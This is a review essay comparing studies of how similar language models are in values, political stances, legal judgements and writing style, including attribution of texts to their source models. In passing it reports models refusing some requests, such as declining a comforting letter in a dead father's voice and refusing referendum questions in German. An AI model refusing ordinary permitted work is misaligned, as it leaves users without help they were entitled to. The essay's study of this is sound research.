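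The second method used 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each value. Huang and colleagues divided the 20 actions into five questions with four options each. In one example, a separated parent complains that their three-year-old will meet the father's new partner without the consultation the parents had agreed on. The options are to insist on a say in all such plans, to propose a meeting about the agreement, to focus on the child's fun, or to remind the father of the family's traditions.

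Random choice among the ten values would give each 10% of the answers, so a value's score is its share of the answers minus 10%. If a model chooses benevolence in 18% of its answers, benevolence scores +8 percentage points.

### Ten models with nearly the same profile

Huang and colleagues tested five American models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and five Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. On the dilemmas, the profiles of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall in exact proportion. The models were less alike on the questionnaire, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.70 with the others, while all other pairs were above 0.85. Across both tests, the correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

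The profiles varied more with the subject of the dilemma than with the company that made the model. Each model had one kind of profile for dilemmas about relationships and ethics and another for those about work, money and education. Huang and colleagues conclude that companies' training has produced a "strikingly homogenized" set of values, regardless of country.

### What averaging hides

The comparison with people is unfair, because each model's profile summarises far more answers than each person's. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, while the 47 people kept in the analysis answered about 107 questions each. When the researchers repeated a few questions with the options in a different order, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time.

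A small sample of answers lowers the measured correlation between two people even if their values are identical. Suppose everyone has the same true profile, and its ten shares have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 107 answers, each share has a sampling error of about √(0.1 × 0.9 / 107), or 2.9 points, so two people's measured profiles would have an expected correlation of about 3² / (3² + 2.9²) = 0.52. With 15,000 answers, the error is about 0.2 points and the expected correlation is 0.99. If the true shares had a standard deviation of 6 points, the expected correlation between people would rise to 0.81. Chance could therefore produce much of the gap between people and models, although strongly negative correlations suggest that some people's values differ.

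Averaging people's answers removes most of this error and cancels out many of their real differences. Huang and colleagues found that the average profile of the 47 people correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of the models. So people who disagree with one another can have an average profile that matches the models' about as well as the models match each other.

Equal totals can also hide opposite choices, as in this invented example.

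| Dilemma | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A friend asks to borrow next month's rent | lend it (benevolence) | keep it (security) |
| A sick relative needs care that could cost you your job | keep the job (security) | give the care (benevolence) |
| **Profile** | benevolence 50%, security 50% | benevolence 50%, security 50% |

The two profiles are identical, but a user with either dilemma would get opposite advice. Huang and colleagues showed that the profiles barely change with the prompt's wording or the temperature. That finding has the same limitation, because individual answers can change while the total stays the same.

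The options may also explain part of the agreement. One option, proposing a meeting about the agreement in the dilemma, is more sensible advice than another, insisting on a say in everything. If the actions written for power are usually worse advice than those written for benevolence, models and people will both avoid them, whatever weight they give to power. Experts correctly matched actions to values 91% of the time, but that doesn't show the actions were equally good advice.

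A fairer test would draw 107 answers from each model and compare the resulting correlations with people's. It would also count how often two models choose the same option on the same question. Huang and colleagues have published the models' answers, so both calculations are possible.

### Models and the World Values Survey

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that advanced models share a narrow, idealised core of values that lies outside the range of human values. The study compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, between 2017 and 2022. Each model answered 242 of the survey's questions in 625 imagined situations, which varied in economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy. The researchers decided which of Schwartz's values each question counted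 for or against, then added up the answers.

The two most different countries in the survey were 0.484 apart, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that most models were further than that from even the closest country. About half of the models in their main table also varied less across the 625 situations than the people of any country vary among themselves. But this compares one model with a whole population, and one person who took the survey 625 times would probably also vary less than a nation does. A small spread within each model is intra-model repetition, which doesn't show whether different models have the same values.

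The main table suggests that they often don't.

| Model | Three highest-scoring values | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | universalism, hedonism, benevolence | 1.505 |
| GPT-5 | stimulation, hedonism, universalism | 0.974 |
| Kimi K2 | stimulation, self-direction, hedonism | 0.945 |
| DeepSeek Chat | stimulation, self-direction, achievement | 0.920 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | achievement, stimulation, conformity | 0.608 |
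| Doubao 1.5 | universalism, stimulation, self-direction | 0.536 |
| Hunyuan 7B | hedonism, power, benevolence | 0.410 |

The models agree to some extent, with Stimulation ranking first for nine of the twelve that the researchers class as closed, although OpenAI built six of those nine. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 must be at least 0.897 apart, because one is 1.505 from the human average and the other is 0.608 from it. That is more than the average distance between people, which the researchers put at 0.527, so the two models can't both belong to a narrow core.

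Not all the models are clearly outside the human range. Zhang, Chen and colleagues sorted the survey's respondents into five groups. The centre of the smallest group, which contains about a tenth of the respondents, is 0.691 from the human average, further than Claude Opus 4.6 or Doubao 1.5. These two models could still have combinations of values that no group of people has, but their distance from the average doesn't show that they do. The researchers' maps of models and people show most models clustered at the edge, but two-dimensional maps can be misleading, as the picture of the time metaphors was.

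### The order of values and the size of scores

Huang and colleagues found that models' average profile correlates closely with people's, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured distance and found most models far from people. Both findings can be right, because a correlation compares only the pattern of the scores, while a distance also depends on their size.

Suppose people on average score +2 for benevolence, 0 for security and −2 for power, while a model scores +8, 0 and −8. The correlation is exactly 1 because the model's scores are all four times as large. But the distance between the two profiles is √(6² + 0² + 6²) = 8.5, which is three times the distance between people's profile and one with no preferences, where every score is 0 (2.8). Huang and colleagues report this kind of difference in their own data, where models' profiles were separate from people's mainly because models gave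 more extreme scores.

Size can't explain the whole disagreement, because the two studies also rank the values differently. On Huang and colleagues' questionnaire, models rated power among the lowest values, and people's average ratings followed nearly the same pattern (a correlation of 0.91). Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead converted answers about religion, politics and economics into scores for Schwartz's values, and in those scores power is the second-highest value for people as a whole. Their "power" may therefore not measure the same thing as the questionnaire's.

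Even within one study, a model's value profile depends on how it is measured. Huang and colleagues found that questionnaire and dilemma profiles had a correlation of only 0.32 for models, compared with 0.41 for people. Two models that rate the same values highly on a questionnaire might therefore still give different advice.

### Requests that set two values against each other

Comparing models request by request avoids the averaging problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI this way in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude, then had AI models write requests that put two of these values in conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising,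 without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. A chatbot can follow the instruction or protect the company from a bad decision.

For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible replies, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and scored each of the 12 models' replies on that scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the 12 scores for whichever of the request's two values divides the models more. If six models score 6 and six score 3, the disagreement is 1.5, the threshold that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used for wide disagreement.

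More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests divided most of the models in this way. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000. The second figure is less striking than it sounds because 12 models form 66 pairs, and only one pair has to disagree. Each model also has only one score per request, so some of the disagreement may come from random variation in a model's own replies. The requests were also unusual, because the researchers designed them to contain conflicts and rewrote many to make the user more opinionated. These figures show that models can disagree about values, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

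For many values, the models differed by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency and technical excellence. Business effectiveness and social equity didn't follow this pattern, and models from the same company could differ widely on them. But the method favours finding differences, because the researchers used only the requests with the most disagreement and asked Claude 4 Opus which values distinguished each model from the others. Values that all 12 models shared would hardly appear in the results.

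Some replies show the differences directly. When an undecided voter demanded to know whom to support for US president, GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden and Grok 4 named Kamala Harris. Three Claude models declined to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the models that most often differed from at least nine of the other 11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did so because it applied a stricter moral standard.

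### What companies say they want

We would expect models to have similar values if every company told its models to follow the same principles. When Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did their study, OpenAI's Model Spec was the only detailed public specification of how a company wanted its models to behave. The April 2025 version instructs models to assume users have good intentions, take an objective point of view and have no agenda of their own.

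Such principles leave much to interpretation. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with the document. The three judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The researchers considered both replies defensible, but neither met the principle of objectivity.

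Models can also agree with each other while departing from their company's principles. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although OpenAI's published principles say models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Those principles also call for factual accuracy, so the models had to break one principle or the other. A company's published principles are therefore a poor guide to how its models resolve conflicts between them, and two companies' models may not share values even if their documents are similar.

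### Political questionnaires and real votes

Results on political questions can depend greatly on the choice of test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. One question is whether the country should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. All the models fell in a narrow area on the centre-left, and neither the developer's country nor whether the weights were public predicted a model's position.

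Leading models from 19 families scored 92.3% for agreement with one another, compared with 88.6% for politicians in the same Swiss party. The score is lenient toward mild disagreement because it uses squared differences between answers, so "rather yes" against "rather no" still counts as 75% agreement. Two models could lean opposite ways on 31% of the questions and still score 92.3%. A plain "yes" against a plain "no" counts as 0%, so politicians may score lower partly because they give more emphatic answers.

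Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held from 2021 to 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. Switzerland publishes the summaries in four languages, so the test could also show whether the language changes the vote. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all the questions in German, which left eight models to compare.

| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same vote in all four |
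|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50% |

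In German, Grok voted yes on three of the 48 referendum proposals and Llama on 31, so they disagreed on at least 28. Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests that they were generally reluctant to approve change. The difference between the models was not mainly between left and right. In the referendums, most of the models agreed more with centrist parties than with the left-wing parties they had matched on the questionnaire. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

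As with refusal rates, similar percentages don't prove that two models voted alike. But GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss public on 47 of the 48 proposals and the next-closest model on 46, so the two must have agreed on at least 45. They may have remembered the results, in which case they shared facts rather than values. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches on votes held after a model's release, but there were few such votes to check.

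### Differences by country

A developer's country seems to matter more when the questions concern its own government. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government's position, while the other models mostly took the opposite one. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) found that models built in different regions made different moral judgements of political figures.

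These results may be compatible with those from the Swiss questionnaire, on which Chinese and Western models gave similar answers. The Chinese government has little reason to care what a chatbot recommends about Swiss wages. Models can agree on ordinary policy and still differ sharply on a few sensitive subjects, and a score averaged over many issues would hide those differences.

All nine models leaned the same way on only eight of the 24 issues (33%), but that is far more than the roughly 0.4% expected if each had picked sides by tossing a coin.

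### Differences by language

The political position a model takes can depend more on the language of the request than on which company made the model. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models from five countries to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, a model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten under a neutral instruction. A simple classifier, trained to tell the first two kinds apart, then scored the neutral passages from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case in favour).

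The wording of the request within a single language and topic accounted for 88% of the variation in these scores. Effects involving language accounted for about 7.4%, and effects involving the model for about 1.4%. No language was consistently more conservative than another, because the direction of the difference between languages depended on the topic.

The models tended to shift in the same way. The average pattern of ten models correlated at 0.61 with the pattern of the eleventh, or about 0.9 after correcting for sampling error. Part of this agreement could come from the translations, since every model received the same translated phrases. Amayuelas and colleagues tested this by replacing words with near-synonyms, such as "about" with "regarding". This moved the scores by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

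This is good evidence that models respond similarly to a change of language, but not that they hold the same political positions. Each score is relative to the model's own arguments. If one model writes a mild case for immigration and another a passionate one, a neutral passage with a score of 0 could reflect a different position for each model.

A second test in the same study comes closer to showing a shared political leaning. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of passages for and against each topic and judged that the tested model had favored one side in 14.5% of them. All 11 models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change. In the uneven pairs, the models favored the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. Another judge found only 2.8% of pairs uneven, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the judges agreed on the topics and the direction.

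The language of the questions affects some models' answers more than others'. In Barmettler's referendum test, GPT-5.4 voted almost the same way in every language, while Llama went from 65% yes in German to 94% in Italian. Mistral's 82% yes rate in Romansh is less reliable because the model refused 42% of the questions in that language. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found unequal shifts when five models took a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, although all five stayed on the economic left in all three languages. Two models can therefore look more alike in one language than in another.

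### Judgements of what is reasonable

Law often requires people to act "reasonably" without defining the word exactly, so asking what is reasonable is a useful test of judgement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for a reasonable number in answer to 25 legal questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. Each model answered every question 20 times. About 250 people in the United States answered the same questions, and about 250 others gave the ideal number instead of a reasonable one.

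The models were usually more uniform than people. The researchers measured spread by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an answer from the middle answer. They list it for 22 questions, and models had the smaller spread on 13, people on five, with four ties. On the price of a permit to demonstrate in a public park, most models answered $50, and their spread was $0, compared with $75 for people. The spread is calculated from all the models' answers together, so it doesn't separate repetition within a model from agreement between models, but a spread of zero across 26 models requires a good deal of both.

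Immigration was an exception. When asked how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal, models gave a median of 90 days with a spread of 60 days, while people gave a median of 10 days with a spread of 8. Models also gave longer limits for bans on working for a competitor (12 months, against 6 for people) and a lower share of profits that carmakers should be expected to spend on extra safety features (5%, against 15%). Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco suggest that models may favour governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to test this.

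Some of these answers may reflect knowledge of the law rather than values. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours for a landlord's notice, which is the legal minimum in several US states. Ninety days is the period US immigration law normally allows for carrying out a removal order. The instructions asked for a "legally reasonable" quantity, so a model that recalled such a rule had good reason to use it, while people had to answer without looking anything up. Asking models both what the law says and what it should say would help separate the two explanations.

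## Measurements of tone, layout, grammar and wording

Most of the tests described so far exclude style by asking for a single word, a letter or a vote. Studies of form examine features such as lists, headings, sentence patterns and stock phrases. The broadest is by Qiu and colleagues, from November 2026.

### Twenty-five ways to compare two answers

Qiu and colleagues took 300 requests from Infinity-Chat and removed any instructions about style or layout, such as "write in bullet points". Eighteen models answered each request many times. After they discarded refusals and broken answers, 279 requests had at least 30 usable answers from every model. Fifteen of the models come from five families with public weights (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), with one model per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The other three are small commercial models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI.

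The researchers compared pairs of answers on 25 measures. Four of these concern content or shared wording. Embedding similarity compares whole answers. Sentence matching compares each sentence with the closest one in the other answer, averages the similarity scores for each answer's sentences, and combines the two averages. Two older measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L, count runs of words that both answers contain.

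Sentence matching is stricter than comparing whole answers because extra material lowers the score. Suppose each sentence in a two-sentence answer has a close match (0.9) in a four-sentence answer, but the longer answer's other two sentences match nothing well (0.5). The average is 0.9 when matching the short answer to the long one and 0.7 in the other direction, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.79. Without the two extra sentences, the score would be 0.9.

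The other 21 measures describe each answer separately and then compare the descriptions. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer has a heading, a list, a stock opening ("Great question!") or a stock closing ("Let me know if you need anything else"). The measure for openings records only whether an answer has a stock opening, so "Sure!" and "Absolutely!" count as the same. Other measures are quantities, such as length, reading level and vocabulary range, which is roughly how many words a text runs before it becomes repetitive. The rest are profiles, such as the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, or the mix of 28 emotional categories.

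### What readers notice

To find out which measures match people's impressions, Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers from 1 (as different as possible) to 5 (nearly identical). Three people rated each pair, first overall and then, a day later, on meaning and form separately. Overall ratings depended mostly on meaning (a correlation of 0.71 with form held constant), but form also mattered (0.33 with meaning held constant).

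| Measure | Correlation with judged meaning | Correlation with judged form |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Sentence matching | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | 0.525 | 0.260 |
| Both or neither use a list | 0.161 | 0.590 |
| Similar length | 0.217 | 0.412 |
| Both or neither use headings | 0.108 | 0.389 |
| Both or neither have a stock opening | 0.031 | −0.007 |

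Embedding similarity therefore tracked meaning moderately and form hardly at all. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 90 pairs. The 95% interval for embeddings and meaning runs from 0.22 to 0.59, which overlaps with the interval for sentence matching (0.46 to 0.72). The raters also agreed much less about meaning than about form, which limits how closely any measure can match their ratings of meaning.

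The correlations with form may not hold for ordinary answers. The original pairs had too little variety in layout, so Qiu and colleagues edited some of them to add or remove headings, bullet points and stock phrases while keeping the meaning. These edits probably increased layout's effect on the ratings. Even so, the raters paid little attention to openings, so a habit that distinguishes two chatbots in the data may not make them seem very different to a reader.

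### The N score

The 25 measures use different units, from characters to probabilities. To rank them, Qiu and colleagues turned each into a distance and calculated a normalised similarity:

*N* = (random − inter) / (random − intra)

Here "intra" is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same request, "inter" is the average distance between two models' answers to the same request, and "random" is the average distance between answers drawn from any models and any requests. *N* is 1 if two models' answers are as close as two answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs.

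| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Emotional profile | 0.062 | 0.115 | 0.325 | 0.797 |
| Parts of speech | 0.016 | 0.034 | 0.077 | 0.715 |
| List or no list | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
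| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Vocabulary range | 21.6 | 38.2 | 46.5 | 0.332 |
| Headings or none | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening or none | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Stock closing or none | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

For embeddings, the calculation is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794, or 0.905 using unrounded distances. For openings, it is (0.357 − 0.324) / (0.357 − 0.068) = 0.033 / 0.289, or 0.115 using unrounded distances.

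The score has a serious weakness. Some habits have nothing to do with the request, such as greeting the user before every answer. For a habit like that, changing the request makes no difference, so a random pair is just like a pair from two models, except that occasionally both answers happen to come from the same model. With *K* models, this happens once in *K* draws:

random = intra / *K* + inter × (1 − 1/*K*)

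Putting this into the formula for *N* gives −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.06 for 18 models, however much the models differ. If nine models always greet the user and nine never do, two answers from the same model never disagree about greeting, while answers from two different models disagree 53% of the time. If nine models greet the user half the time and the other nine 60% of the time, the two disagreement rates are 49.0% and 49.5%. The models are then almost indistinguishable, but *N* is still −0.06.

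The raw distances show that models differ in how they open, which a low *N* for openings does not. One answer had a stock opening and the other didn't in 7% of pairs from the same model and 32% of pairs from different models. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem with *N*, treat it as a relative ranking and report the raw distances with it.

Embeddings have the opposite problem. Random pairs concern unrelated subjects, so almost any two answers to the same request look close by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of answers to the same request that express different ideas. These had a similarity of about 0.70, or a distance of 0.30. With 0.30 as the random distance, *N* for embeddings would be 0.124 / 0.199, or 0.62. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different embedding models.

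### Shared and distinct habits

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". In their measurements, the models' responses are similar in general meaning, emotional profile and grammatical make-up, but differ in headings, vocabulary range, openings and closings.

The raw distances support most of this. When two models answered, only one of them used headings in 40% of pairs, five times the rate for two answers from the same model. For lists, the rates were 16% and 7%, so different models usually matched on whether to use one. Answers from two models also differed in length by about 1,500 characters on average, three times the difference within one model.

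The evidence that vocabulary range is distinctive is weaker. The distance between models was 1.8 times the distance within one, nearly the same ratio as for embeddings (1.7). Vocabulary range ranks as distinctive and embeddings as shared largely because random pairs differ much more in subject than in vocabulary. Ratios are also an imperfect guide because the measures have different scales, but a conclusion that depends on the choice of scale needs caution.

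The study also has no human baseline, so the shared habits may not be unique to chatbots. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) includes one. It compares the style of a model's continuation of a text with that of the human continuation, then divides the difference by the normal variation between two consecutive human passages. A result well above 1 means that the model's style differs from the human style by more than human writing normally varies.

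Qiu and colleagues used only English requests, and most of their models are small because collecting at least 30 answers per request from the largest commercial models would have been expensive. They also turned off extended reasoning where a model offered it, so the chatbots most people use could behave differently.

### Changes from 2024 to 2026

The five families with public weights allow a comparison over time. Each model became more repetitive, with the distance between its answers falling significantly on 17 of the 25 measures and rising on five. The distance between different models' answers rose on 14 measures and fell on seven.

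| Distance between models | Change from 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching | +9.6% |
| Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | +3.2% |
| List or no list | −39.8% |
| List items per 100 words | −21.1% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Vocabulary range | +78.0% |
| Stock opening or none | +85.1% |
| Stock closing or none | +169.0% |

The fall in embedding distance agrees with Patel and colleagues' finding that whole answers have become more alike, but the content of individual sentences diverged. Length could explain part of this divergence, because models came to differ more in how much they write, and a long answer contains sentences with no counterpart in a short one. The models may cover the same main points while some add more detail than others.

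Models became more similar in when they used lists, the feature that correlated best with readers' judgements of form, but less similar in their openings and closings, which readers hardly noticed. Users could therefore find newer chatbots more alike in form even though the chatbots diverged on more measures than they converged on.

These trends come from only five models a year, which form ten pairs. If none of the five ended with an offer of further help and then one started doing so every time, it would differ from the others in four of the ten pairs, and the distance would rise from 0 to 0.4. A single company's decision could therefore change the average substantially. The researchers tested significance by resampling the requests, which shows that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual requests, but not that five other model families would have changed in the same way.

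### Two models at successive stages of training

Qiu and colleagues also compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning. It fell to 0.172 after preference optimization and to 0.164 after the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. The models also became more alike during preference optimization as measured by sentence matching and shared wording.

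Many differences in the two models' layout and manner became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. By the end of training, they differed more often in their headings, openings and closings, but wrote closer to the same number of list items. The gap in vocabulary range widened during preference optimization and narrowed in the last stage.

Training can therefore make two models more similar in content even as some of their habits of presentation diverge. This evidence comes from one pair of small models, both made by the Allen Institute for AI, so shared methods and data may have contributed to the convergence. The comparison with base models is also rough, because the base models needed three worked examples to answer reliably.

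### Grammar and sentence length

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) analysed sentences with the English Resource Grammar, which gives a much more detailed picture of grammar than counting parts of speech. Linguists wrote its rules by hand, and a computer uses them to work out the full structure of a sentence. The grammar also sorts words into types by how they combine with other words. In "Critics said the plan failed", for example, "said" belongs to a type of verb that introduces a clause.

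Gude and colleagues analysed opening paragraphs from *The New York Times* and had models write their own versions from the headline and the first three words. Six were base models from 2023, and six were newer models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The team measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is used to calculate the effective number.

The newspaper's own writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Journalists used a wider variety of sentence constructions than any model, and the newer models used a narrower variety than the older ones. The older models used a wider variety of word types than the journalists, but that variety fell in the newer models, even more than variety in sentence constructions did.

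| | Journalists, 2025 | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length (tokens) | 22.2 | 18.2 to 19.4 | 25.6 to 29.9 |
| Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | 32% | 35% to 39% | 1% to 4% |
| Fragments | 12% | 10% to 13% | 2% |
| Sentences the grammar could analyse | 94.8% | 96.4% to 97.7% | 97.9% to 98.5% |

The newer models wrote almost no short sentences. They ended sentences with phrases such as "killing all on board" more often than journalists did, while journalists used more proper names and more verbs like "said". Although long, the newer models' sentences were easier for the computer to analyse than the journalists'. Gude and colleagues suggest that the models avoid names, dates and quotations so as not to state something false.

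The instructions could explain part of the change. The older models continued the text, while the researchers told the newer ones to write a single paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences. A limit like that can encourage long sentences. The study therefore can't separate the effects of newer models, instruction training and a different prompt.

Its diversity scores also measure variety within each model, not similarity between models. The table is better evidence of convergence. All six newer models, from four companies, wrote longer sentences than the journalists and far fewer short ones. But the models still differed in some ways. GPT-4o, unlike the others, used very few dashes, semicolons or quotations.

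### Repeated sentence patterns

Two phrases can have the same grammar but few words in common. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". Both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun, but they share only the word "a".

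Shaib and colleagues define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that recurs often in a collection of texts. They labelled every word with its part of speech, found the 100 most frequent sequences of a given length, and counted how many texts contained at least one. When models summarised film reviews, 95% of the summaries contained a six-word template, compared with 38% of texts written by people.

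Length accounts for much of that gap, because a longer text has more chances to include a template. The researchers also measured templates per word. For film reviews, the human summaries had 0.040 templates per word, while the models ranged from 0.041 (GPT-4o and OLMo), about the same as people, to 0.151 (Llama 3), nearly four times as many. For news summaries, every model used templates about two to three times as often as people did. For medical reviews, which follow a strict formula, seven of the nine models used them less often than people did.

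The researchers looked for templates in each model's texts separately, so a high rate shows that a model repeats its own patterns. But different models also shared some patterns. For example, 83 of OLMo's 500 film summaries and 90 of Mistral's 500 contained the sequence adjective, noun, "and", adjective, noun, as in "dry humour and quiet sadness".

These patterns may come from the text that models learn from. Shaib and colleagues searched a sample of OLMo's pretraining data and found about three quarters of the model's templates among the most common sequences there, compared with about a third of other sequences. The first saved copy of OLMo had already learned the templates, long before its chat training. Companies that use similar pretraining text could therefore end up with models that produce similar sentence patterns, though the study examined only one model's training data.

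Grammatical patterns can also remain common when repeated phrases become rarer. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) compares two collections of children's stories written by AI models. In the older collection, 59% of the stories contain "once upon a time". In the newer one, the most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7%. But 89% of the newer stories still contain a common six-word grammatical template, compared with 100% of the older ones.

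### Naming the model behind a text

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that five chatbots wrote differently enough for a classifier to tell them apart. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained the classifier on 10,000 answers per chatbot. It correctly identified the source of the remaining answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

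They then removed different kinds of information from the answers and trained the classifier again.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original answer | 97.1% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation or layout | 88.9% |
| The layout alone, with the text replaced by a filler | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

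Word choice is enough to identify which chatbot wrote most answers, and layout alone is enough for many. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude used "according to the text", with fewer headings and less bold type. Summaries of the answers drop most of the original wording and layout but still reveal the source far more often than chance, which suggests that content differs too. Part of that difference may be the amount of detail, because GPT-4o explained things at greater length.

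*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from eight families and a simpler classifier. The classifier identified the source of 81% of the original answers, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to 56% when the researchers paraphrased each answer, trimmed its beginning and end, and removed layout, capitals and punctuation. When the classifier used only features such as length, layout and punctuation, the same changes reduced its accuracy from 52% to 23%. Related models were harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, accuracy was between 61% and 72%, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

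Current chatbots can identify which company's model wrote a text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies and other developers, and asked which model had written each. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It also described GPT models as hedging and often using aphorisms, Claude as treating opposing views fairly and ending quietly, and Gemini as piling up adjectives and inventing named sources for its news articles.

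For the other eight developers, Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time. It and two other models attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think most mistaken attributions to Claude occurred because the models didn't recognise a new competitor and named a familiar company instead. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions, because their texts had some of Claude's habits, including its dry wit. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed most texts by two earlier Kimi models to Moonshot. Anthropic has accused both developers of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, and the change in style is consistent with that.

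Training different models on the same chatbot's answers can make their writing harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers instead trained two copies of one base model on answers from different chatbots, the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

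### Recognisable models with a common style

Models that a classifier can identify almost perfectly may still have converged. The classifier's accuracy depends on how far apart two models are compared with each model's own variation, not on how far either is from human writing.

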